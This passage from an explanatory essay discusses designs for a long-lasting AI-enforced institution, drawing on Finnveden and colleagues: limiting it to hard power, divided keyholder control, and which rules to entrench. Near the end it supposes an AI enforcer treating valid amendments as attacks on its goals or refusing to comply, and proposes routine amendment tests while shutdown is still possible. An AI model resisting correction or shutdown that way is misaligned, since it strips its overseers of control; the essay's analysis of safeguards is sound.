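**Limiting only hard power** would leave laws, taxes and most other matters to ordinary politics. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might need to control little more than extremely destructive weapons and unauthorized settlement in space. This design would entrench much less than a treaty that also divided up the world's wealth, but it wouldn't be neutral. If the enforcer prevented invasions and armed revolts but left each government its police, it would protect dictators from two things that have removed them in the past. If it disarmed the police as well, it would have to take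 over much of their work.

**Divided control** would require several keyholders to approve any change to the enforcer's instructions. If courts, elected assemblies or smaller states held some of the keys, people outside the original bargain could block an abuse, though they might not be able to win a reform. Pausing the enforcer could require fewer keyholders than expanding its powers. For example, if five of seven had to approve a new power but any three could pause the enforcer, an abuse would be easier to stop than to start. But three keyholders friendly to a cheating state could also pause it, so inspections might have to continue during a pause.

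There is some evidence that giving more people a say helps an agreement last. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions ratified by the public lasted longer in democracies, but not in autocracies, where the public has little real choice. None of the four designs guarantees a voice to people born after the signing.

All four also depend on the AI accepting a valid change. An AI built to protect its original goals might treat an amendment as an attack on them, so obeying the amendment procedure would have to be one of those goals from the start. The founders would have to trust the AI on this as much as on anything else.

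### What might be worth making permanent

Finnveden and colleagues don't think permanence is always bad. People might reasonably want to protect basic human rights forever, or prevent even a single use of weapons that could end civilization. Some lasting rules may be needed to keep a future government from entrenching something much worse. They think it could be good for an institution to resist all sources of change except a few accepted ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

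It is hard to know which rules to entrench. A permanent settlement among the great powers of 1800 would probably have protected colonial empires and slavery, and those powers might have described both as basic property rights. This is a reason to entrench the means of correcting mistakes, such as free criticism and fair elections, rather than particular views of how people should live. Even these means need definitions, and whoever defined a fair election would have a good deal of lasting power.

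An order could also become entrenched without anyone deciding that it should. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution might at first be stable for only a few decades, then gradually work to make itself last for centuries. There might be no obvious moment when change stopped being possible. As a precaution, the parties could regularly use the amendment procedure on minor rules while they can still switch off the enforcer if it refuses to comply.
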